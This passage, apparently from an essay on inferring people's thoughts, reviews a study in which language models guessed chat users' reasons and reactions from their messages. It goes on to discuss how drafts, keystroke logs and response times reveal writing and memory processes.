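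This produced 10,174 thoughts attached to 2,155 conversations. The researchers first had a language model score how much of each thought was already in the user's message, from 1 (none) to 5 (all of it). They then prompted GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to infer the thoughts from the conversation, and had a different model score each guess against the person's note.

| What the judge compared with the person's note | Reasons | Reactions |
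|---|---|---|
| The user's own message | 3.22 | 2.00 |
| A model's guess, averaged over three models | 2.93 | 2.54 |

The first row measures how much people revealed in their messages, and the second measures how well models inferred the rest. On the second scale, 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means that the guess captures part of the thought but not its core. The models were worse at inferring reactions than reasons, even though they could usually see what the user wrote next.

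The user's next message sometimes misled the models. One user asked for a quick meal to prepare before the gym, received a detailed plan, and replied that he didn't have a microwave. GPT-5.4 inferred that he was partly dissatisfied, but he had begun his note with "Wow" and praised the level of detail. Another user asked for a three-day workout plan, got nutrition advice as well, and then asked for a diet. Gemini inferred that he was satisfied, but he had complained in his note that he never asked for nutrition advice. Both guesses were reasonable, because either message could have come from a pleased or a disappointed user.

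Testing people on the same conversations would help explain the models' scores. If human readers also scored about 2.5 on reactions, the main problem would be missing information rather than a weakness of the models.

The notes also helped the same three models predict each user's next message. When the models had the notes as well as the conversation, the average similarity between their predictions and the real messages rose from 21.6 to 30.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, which is the 41.7% relative gain that Jin and colleagues report. This is a substantial improvement, but most predictions were probably still far from what people wrote.

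Some of the gain could come from the timing of the notes. People could write them at any point, even after the ten minutes were up. Someone could therefore ask for a shorter list and only then note that the previous reply was too long. Each note has a timestamp, so researchers can test this by using only notes written before the person sent the next message.

The notes are verbal reports, with the weaknesses that Nisbett and Wilson found. Jin and colleagues describe them as "thoughts-as-reported" rather than "thoughts-as-occurred", and accept that people may have thought differently because they knew they would have to write notes. Asking for reasons also invites people to come up with an explanation, which Ericsson and Simon warned against. A model could therefore get a perfect score by matching a user's mistaken account of why she sent a message. ThoughtTrace is a good test of whether models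 can infer what people would say they were thinking, but a weaker test of whether models can infer what caused the message.

### Evidence from the writing process

A record of how someone wrote a text can distinguish between explanations that the finished text alone cannot. Drafts show which ideas the author dropped. A keystroke log also records the order of the changes and the pauses between them, and an eye tracker shows what the author reread before making a change.

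Suppose the bat-and-ball solver typed her answer, and the log shows that she entered "10" and deleted it. To continue the invented example, say this happens 30% of the time when people correct themselves and 1% of the time when they go straight to five cents. The probability that she corrected herself then rises from 0.25 to

(0.23 × 0.9 × 0.3) / (0.23 × 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.77 × 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.91.

A deletion in the log would be much more informative than her entire finished answer. If the log contains no deletion, the probability falls only to 0.19, because she may have caught the mistake before typing anything.

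Response times can separate processes that lead to identical answers. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966), the psychologist Saul Sternberg had people memorise up to six digits, then showed them a single digit and asked whether it was on the list. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to their response time, whether the correct answer was yes or no. If people had checked the digits one by one and stopped at a match, they would have checked only about half the list on average before answering yes, so each extra digit should have added about half as much time to a yes as to a no. The equal increases are evidence against that kind of search, although later theorists showed that comparing all the digits at once could produce the same pattern if longer lists slowed the comparison.

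Sternberg could average over many short trials, but an author writes an essay only once. If she pauses for 20 seconds before a sentence, she might be weighing an objection, looking for a word or dealing with an interruption. An eye tracker could show that she looked back at her opening claim, but not whether she had started to doubt it. A researcher could replay the keystroke log soon afterwards and ask her about the pause. Her answer would be another verbal report, but it would concern a single moment, and the researcher could check it against what she deleted or typed next.
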